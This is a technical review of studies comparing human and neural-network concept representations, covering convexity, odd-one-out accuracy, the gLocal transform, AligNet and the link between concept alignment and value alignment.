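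At each layer, the researchers computed odd-one-out accuracy and the average graph score of 27 broad THINGS categories. The table shows averages over the six pretrained and the six fine-tuned networks.

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convexity, pretrained | 14.6% | 43.4% | 42.3% |
| Graph convexity, fine-tuned | 14.9% | 48.5% | 69.2% |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, pretrained | 37.5% | 43.0% | 37.7% |
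| Odd-one-out accuracy, fine-tuned | 37.6% | 44.6% | 38.3% |

In the first half of the networks, convexity and odd-one-out accuracy both rose, with a correlation of 0.91 across layers. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for the pretrained networks and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones, whose categories became more convex while their similarities became less human-like. From the first layer to the last, the fine-tuned networks' convexity rose by 54 points, but their odd-one-out accuracy rose by less than one point.

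The pretrained networks varied widely around their averages. Of the six networks, the larger ViT had the most convex categories in its last layer (58.7%) but the lowest odd-one-out accuracy (34.5%), barely better than guessing. In BEiT, convexity fell to about 20% in the last layer, and accuracy fell too. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that BEiT and data2vec build up concepts in the middle layers and then break them down into simpler features to fill in the hidden parts of the image.

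This rise and fall explains why the two scores correlated so strongly (0.95 to 0.99) across all layers of the pretrained BEiT and data2vec networks. After fine-tuning, these correlations dropped to between 0.27 and 0.70. In ViT, they were 0.62 to 0.68 both before and after fine-tuning.

### Changing one property and measuring the other

Dorszewski and colleagues also tested how convexity changes when a network's similarities become more human-like. They fitted a linear transformation to people's odd-one-out choices at three layers of each network and recomputed both scores. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

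| Layer | Accuracy, pretrained | Convexity, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Convexity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4.9 | +1.7 | +5.0 | +1.5 |
| Middle | +9.7 | +0.4 | +9.1 | −2.2 |
| Last | +13.7 | +3.1 | +14.1 | −2.5 |

Convexity rose in the last layer of five of the six pretrained networks. In the middle layer, the changes ranged from −3 to +4.2 points, so there was no consistent effect. In its appendix, the paper interprets the increases in the pretrained networks as a sign that the relation is causal, but in its conclusion it leaves the question of causes to future work.

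The conclusion is more cautious, and geometry supports it. If the fitted transformation is invertible, it can't change whether a region is convex in the Euclidean sense. The 13.7-point gain in accuracy is then a real example of the stretched triangle above, since the similarities become more human-like while exactly the same regions stay convex. The 3.1-point gain in the graph score must come from changes in distances.

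When Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues applied the same kind of transformation to a CLIP model, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept their nearest neighbour. If the same happened in these networks, most photographs must have swapped their neighbours for others from the same broad category, because otherwise the graph scores would have changed much more.

Fine-tuning tests the other direction, because it makes categories more convex without using similarity judgments. These are the changes in the last layer for the smaller and larger network of each family.

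| Family | Change in convexity | Change in odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | +16.0 and +9.6 | +6.6 and +10.0 |
| BEiT | +44.3 and +51.5 | +1.3 and −0.7 |
| data2vec | +26.1 and +14.1 | −7.4 and −6.4 |
| Average | +26.9 | +0.6 |

The average change in accuracy is close to zero because ViT's gains offset data2vec's losses. BEiT had by far the largest increases in convexity, but its accuracy hardly changed. More convex categories therefore don't reliably bring more human-like similarities.

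### What a classifier needs

Dorszewski and colleagues attribute the pattern to the different tasks of a network's layers. Early layers learn to tell concepts apart, and grouping things as people do helps with this. Later layers of a classifier have to separate the classes, so it no longer matters whether a dog is closer to a fish than to a lorry.

Human judgments at different levels of detail support this explanation. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out choices for triplets that tested the boundaries between classes and triplets that compared broadly different categories. A large ViT classifier matched people's choices on 93.7% of the boundary triplets, while a smaller ViT classifier matched them on only 36.1% of the broad comparisons.

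The change also appears during training in a simpler setting. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, each with a color, a shape and an irrelevant number. The networks had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and nothing in the labels indicated that red circles and red squares had anything in common.

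Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar representations anyway. With enough training, the larger networks moved towards the arrangement predicted by neural collapse, with all eight labels equally far apart. This arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while similarities based on colour and shape could remain in earlier layers. In the fine-tuned image networks, similarities were likewise most human-like in the middle layers.

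But complete collapse can't explain the results of Dorszewski and colleagues. If fine-tuning had made all the ImageNet classes equally far apart, an owl would be as close to a lorry as to a wren, and the shortest path between two birds could easily pass through vehicles. The convexity of broad categories should then have fallen, but it rose sharply.

Other studies also found that relations between classes persist through classifier training. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found that the class centres of ImageNet networks still reflected broader categories at the end of training, although this structure gradually weakened. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) found that similarities between classes rise sharply early in training, then become more refined and stabilise.

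A narrower version of the explanation fits better, which is that classifiers keep the members of a broad category near one another, perhaps because they look alike, but don't arrange the broad categories as people do. The 27 randomly scattered clusters had an odd-one-out accuracy of 40%, and the last layers of the fine-tuned networks averaged 38%. The comparison is rough because the real categories differ in size and were not perfectly convex.

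### Other reasons for the correlation

The correlation of 0.91 in early layers could simply reflect depth. Any two quantities that rise from layer to layer will correlate, even if neither affects the other. We can remove the effect of depth by comparing different networks at the same layer. The scores that Dorszewski and colleagues report give these correlations between convexity and odd-one-out accuracy:

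| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained networks | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Six fine-tuned networks | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

With only six networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. There may be a moderate relation in the early and middle layers, but these data can't establish it, and there is no sign of one in the last layer.

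Six also overstates the number of independent models, since the two sizes of a family often behave alike. Dorszewski and colleagues suspect that the training objective affects how convexity and human-like similarity are related, but ViT was the only family pretrained with labels. They also extracted its representations differently, using the vector of a special classification token for ViT and the average of the image patch vectors for the other families. Either difference could explain why ViT's correlations were lower before fine-tuning.

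The two scores may also partly measure the same thing. People defined the 27 categories, and Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues note that people's choices in the THINGS triplets mainly reflect broad categories of this kind. A network that groups animals with animals and food with food will score higher on both. Fitting pretrained networks to human choices rewards them for moving members of a category closer together, which could explain why it made the categories slightly more convex.

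### Separating cause from correlation

To find out whether either property causes the other, researchers could train many copies of one network from different random starting weights. They would assign each copy at random to one of four groups:

- The control group gets no extra training objective.
- The convexity group gets a penalty whenever a point on the straight line between two members of a category falls in another category.
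- The similarity group learns to match human similarity judgments.
- The scrambled group learns to match altered judgments, which keep the similarities within each category but shuffle those between categories.

The researchers would then measure both properties at the same layer in every copy, using objects that they left out of the training.

If human-like relations between categories make regions more convex, the similarity group should end up with more convex regions than the scrambled group. If convexity increases equally in both groups relative to the control group, bringing the members of each category together is enough to produce the increase.

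The convexity group tests the opposite direction, whether convexity leads to human-like relations. Its penalty leaves the network free to stretch the space, so it doesn't directly favour any particular similarities. If convexity does have this effect, the group should do better than the control group on triplets from three different categories, where grouping objects correctly doesn't give the answer. Artificial data like those of Zhao and colleagues would be an easy place to start, because the researchers would know the true similarities and could choose categories that cut across them.

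No published follow-up seems to have done this. Tětková, who co-wrote the original study, lists no later study of both properties in her news up to June 2026. The closest intervention is by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, who fine-tuned image networks on simulated human judgments. Images from the same broad category tended to move closer together, and images from different ones moved apart. This should make broad categories more convex on the graph score, but they don't report convexity in their main results.

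*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the representations of a language model, Llama 3 70B, with older word embeddings. The model's similarities were closer to human ratings, and its representations matched the THINGS categories more clearly. However, grouping clearly into categories does not test whether regions are convex, and one language model is not enough to tell whether the two properties usually go together.

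## Can these comparisons find and repair misaligned concepts?

A concept is misaligned when a model groups or relates the things under that concept differently from how people do. A low similarity score suggests that a model has misaligned concepts, but not which ones they are. Repairing them also requires finding out how they differ from people's concepts and whether the difference affects what the model does.

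For example, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that an image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This matters if someone gives the network a lizard as an example of an animal and wants it to find other animals, but it may not matter if the classifier only has to name what is in a photograph, since it can still tell a lizard from a fern.

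### Do shared values require shared concepts?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. One of its examples is a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, which the paper attributes to the car having no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The rule "never hit a pedestrian" would not have helped if "pedestrian" covered only people on crosswalks.

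In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues make a more formal argument about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what people want from what they do. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know she can walk through it, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

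A better observer infers Alice's preferences, R, together with her understanding of the situation, T, from her route, ζ:

P(R, T | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) P(R, T)

Suppose the observer starts with no idea which place Alice prefers. People who know the way through go to the place they prefer 90% of the time, and people who don't know it always end up at the restaurant. When the observer sees Alice go to the restaurant, their conclusion about her preference depends on what she might know.

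| Observer's assumption | Probability that Alice prefers the bakery |
|---|---|
| She knows the way through | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10% |
| She is as likely to know it as not | 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.95) = 37% |
| She doesn't know it | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |

Rane and colleagues simulated this in three mazes with shortcuts. When a simulated walker didn't understand the shortcuts and could reach its preferred goal in only one maze, a program that inferred only preferences settled on the wrong preference with high confidence. A program that also inferred what the walker understood identified the correct one. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people, whose conclusions were closer to the second program's.

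These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The observer has to model Alice's concepts but doesn't have to share them, and it would do worse without the information that the building was unlocked. It also infers her concepts and values together, rather than learning the concepts first. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly describes value alignment as iterative and two-way. People often cooperate without agreeing on what love or democracy is, although a shared language lets them discuss the difference.

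The argument is stronger when a machine can't make a distinction at all, as with the car. Even a perfect account of what people value doesn't help a system that can't recognise the cases the account applies to. Comparing similarities might reveal a missing distinction, but it would probably not reveal Alice's mistake, which concerns one building.

### The largest differences between two matrices

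The simplest way to find misaligned concepts is to subtract one similarity matrix from the other and inspect the largest differences. In this invented example, both matrices use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pair | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Lizard and lorry | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dog and fern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
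| Dog and lorry | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Fern and lorry | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns of similarities is only 0.04, but most of the disagreement involves the lizard. Two pairs that include it account for 1.0 of the total difference of 1.3, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the model arranges everything differently from people. With many items, researchers can average the size of the differences for each item, which here gives 0.37 for the lizard and 0.10 for the lorry.

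The human and model similarities need comparable scales, and comparing ranks is one way to ensure this. Some of the largest differences will be due to chance. The 1,854 THINGS objects make about 1.7 million pairs, so even rare errors in the human data will make many pairs look misaligned. New participants should judge those pairs before anyone tries to repair the model.

The table doesn't show why the lizard is out of place. Researchers could test whether the background is responsible by showing the model the same lizard on sand and checking whether the model places it farther from the fern.

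### Which dimensions differ?

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties by which people and VGG-16, an image classifier, judge things to be similar. They computed the network's odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets, using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then applied VICE, the method for finding interpretable dimensions, to these choices and to 4.7 million human ones, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

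Two experts sorted the human and network dimensions into visual ones such as "round", semantic ones such as "food-related", and mixtures of the two, without knowing which came from the network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while many of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks had the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

The overall correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.55. Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension with the most similar one from the network, and these pairs had correlations of up to 0.80. But even well-matched dimensions could cover different things. The network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

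Other ways of inspecting the network had not revealed this problem. Mahner and colleagues had highlighted the parts of photographs that contributed most to a dimension, and had generated new images with high values on it. Both methods made the network's dimensions look meaningful and similar to human ones.

The researchers tested whether the differences affected choices by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the choice probabilities changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual or mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions, so their agreement may not extend to new photographs.

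### Which features match?

A comparison can also start from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds when it rebuilds a network's vectors from a few directions in a large dictionary. According to Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, researchers have used "concept alignment" for different properties of such features. Let x₁ and x₂ be two models' vectors for the same input, let ψ₁ and ψ₂ turn them into lists of feature values, and let D₂ turn a list back into a vector of the second model. Then

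translation: D₂(ψ₁(x₁)) = x₂

concept consistency: ψ₁(x₁) = ψ₂(x₂)

Translation works when the first model's features are enough to reconstruct the second model's vector, while concept consistency requires both models to have the same features with the same values. Suppose both dictionaries contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and both models represent an input as (1, 1). One autoencoder may use the first two directions, giving the feature values (1, 1, 0), while the other uses the third, giving (0, 0, 1). Both sets of values reconstruct (1, 1), so translation works, but they have no active feature in common, so concept consistency fails. In experiments by Dhimoila and colleagues, training for one property didn't reliably produce the other.

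Both properties can hold for every input or only for the overall distribution. For example, half of the photographs might show dogs and half cats. If a feature is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats in one model, and the reverse in the other, it has the same distribution in both models but a different value for every photograph. On real data, training that matched only the distributions failed to match individual inputs. Adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data corrected this.

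Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their alignment score against human perception. People saw the images that most strongly activated one feature, then chose which of two other sets of images came from its counterpart in the other system. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for those with low scores. The framework compares models with one another, so diagnosing differences between humans and models would also require a set of human features, such as the VICE dimensions.

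### Similar ratings, different relations

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang such as "This food is gas". The models and 211 students used a scale from 1 to 10 to answer 40 questions about the sentences, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. Each student rated about 32 sentences.

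The researchers measured agreement by correlating people's and models' average ratings on the 40 questions for each type of sentence. They also used RSA to compare the distances between sentences, computed from each sentence's 40 ratings. Models generally agreed with people more on the ratings than on the distances, particularly for idioms and slang.

With the simpler of two prompts, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.60 to 0.90, and its distances at about 0.50 to 0.85. Llama 3.2 3B did much worse on distances, with a correlation of almost zero for sarcastic sentences. Size made little difference among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

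Average ratings can hide differences between individual sentences. If people rate one sarcastic sentence 9 for funniness and another 3, a model that rates them 3 and 9 has the same average. But averaging over 20 sentences also reduces random variation that remains in the distances between individual sentences, so part of the gap between the two measures may be noise. Both measures come from ratings, so the study doesn't show how the models represent the sentences in their hidden layers.

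### Repair by a linear transformation

Repair is easiest when a network has the right information but gives it the wrong weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could predict the human VICE dimensions from a network's vectors. For most networks, the formula explained over 70% of the variation in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices. It did worse on less important dimensions, so a linear transformation can probably correct some concepts better than others.

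The obvious method is to apply the matrix W from linear probing, which Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues call the naive transform. It makes a network's similarities more human-like but damages its finer distinctions. The THINGS choices depend mainly on broad categories, so W can shrink the directions that separate similar things and still predict those choices nearly as well.

Suppose robins are at (1, 0.5), wrens are at (1, −0.5), and the first axis separates animals from vehicles. If W doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by 10, robins and wrens end up 0.1 apart instead of 1. A classifier could stretch the second axis again, but this is hard to learn from five examples of each bird, especially with a penalty on large weights.

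Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed the gLocal transform, which minimises

(1 − α) × human loss + α × local loss + λ‖W − cI‖²

The human loss is high when W makes people's choices improbable. The local loss is high when ImageNet photographs no longer have the same near neighbours. The last term penalises differences between W and cI, a matrix that scales the whole space uniformly. The constants α and λ set the balance between the three terms.

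The results for one CLIP model show why the extra terms matter.

| | Original | Naive transform | gLocal transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Photographs that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for detecting unusual images | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The two transforms match people's odd-one-out choices equally well, but the naive one lowers accuracy in learning from five examples by 20 percentage points. The odd-one-out score alone would not have revealed this drop.

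The gLocal transform's benefits seem to come from the human judgments. When the researchers replaced every human choice with a different one, the transform either changed nothing or made performance substantially worse. But for networks trained only on ImageNet, the transform helped with some broad categories and had almost no effect on other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, which reweighting cannot add.

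### AligNet

AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025, changes the network itself. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a small set of human judgments to generate a much larger artificial one:

1. They chose a teacher model, SigLIP-So400m, which had learned from captioned images, and fitted a linear transformation of its vectors to the THINGS data. They used probabilities from VICE instead of individual choices, so that the teacher would be uncertain where people are. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
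2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the adjusted teacher and grouped the resulting vectors into clusters.
3. They generated ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. For each triplet, they computed the teacher's probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar.
5. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

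The main part of the training loss in the last step is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. If the teacher's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.20. It falls to zero when the two sets are equal.

The generated triplets are needed because the human ones cover only 1,854 photographs. When the researchers fine-tuned two students directly on the human choices, the students almost always became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example.

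The test of AligNet used odd-one-out choices from 473 people for triplets at three levels of detail. A control version of each student was trained with the same teacher, but without the teacher's adjustment to human judgments. Averaged over the seven students, agreement with the majority of people was as follows:

| Triplets | Original | Control | AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
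| Broadly different things | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 61.9% |
| Things from one category | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

AligNet gained 23 percentage points on broad comparisons. Copying the unadjusted teacher, as the control did, accounts for about 10 of those points, and the human judgments seem to account for most of the rest. The judgments made much less difference on the other two kinds of triplet, where the control produced about two thirds of the gain. We would expect this from training data that mainly reflect broad categories.

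In two rows, AligNet's score exceeded the agreement among people because the researchers compared it with the majority choice, and individuals often differ from the majority. One student model, DINOv1, did not get better at comparing things within a category.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before AligNet to between 0.48 and 0.51 after it.

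The researchers also took 200 pairs of photographs on which the AligNet and control versions of one student disagreed most about similarity, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with the control's. The typical difference between the two models is probably smaller, because the test used only their largest disagreements. Both photographs in every pair came from the same ImageNet category, so the test does show that AligNet changed more than the broad categories.

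### Does closer agreement improve performance?

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested whether the students could learn new classes from one example each. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset. It also helped when the training and test images came from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

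Most of the improvement in learning from one example came from copying a strong teacher rather than from human judgments, since the control students improved almost as much. AligNet did better than the control in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage.

Closer agreement sometimes made no difference or came with worse results. SigLIP students became slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs and on artistic renditions of objects, such as sketches. SigLIP2, which was already more accurate than SigLIP, improved little or not at all on these robustness tests and sometimes got worse.

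Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found that more human-aligned networks were more robust when learning from a few examples. Nobody had specifically trained those networks to match people, so their training data or objectives might explain both their alignment and their robustness.

None of these tests involves values. The maze simulations do, but they show the benefit of knowing what a person understands, not of judging similarity as people do. It is therefore too early to treat a higher odd-one-out score as evidence that a model will learn human values more reliably.

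### Whose concepts should a model learn?

AligNet's target averages over people. Its probabilities can show that a third of people disagree, but not who they are or whether they have a reason. This may not matter for concepts such as lizards and ferns, but for a concept such as harm, the people in the minority may be the ones who suffer it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that their models ignore context, which can change what people find similar.

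Human similarities can also be a poor target because people make mistakes and overlook useful patterns. Rane and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players with a move that the player said no human would have made. They consider such behaviour desirable for discovery but dangerous in a self-driving car. Anyone repairing a model should therefore test whether it can still do what it could before, because a repair can easily remove useful distinctions, as the naive transform did.

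The most serious limit for AI safety is that the human judgments are about concrete objects. A photograph of a surgeon operating looks much the same whether or not the patient has consented. To test a model's concept of consent, researchers could describe pairs of situations that differ only in whether someone agreed, was under pressure or understood the risks. They could then check whether the model's similarities and decisions change where people's do.

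AligNet's results for objects are a reason not to assume that a repair will transfer to concepts such as consent. It improved the match with an earlier set of human ratings for animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS contains fewer examples related to those categories. Its photographs don't cover consent at all.
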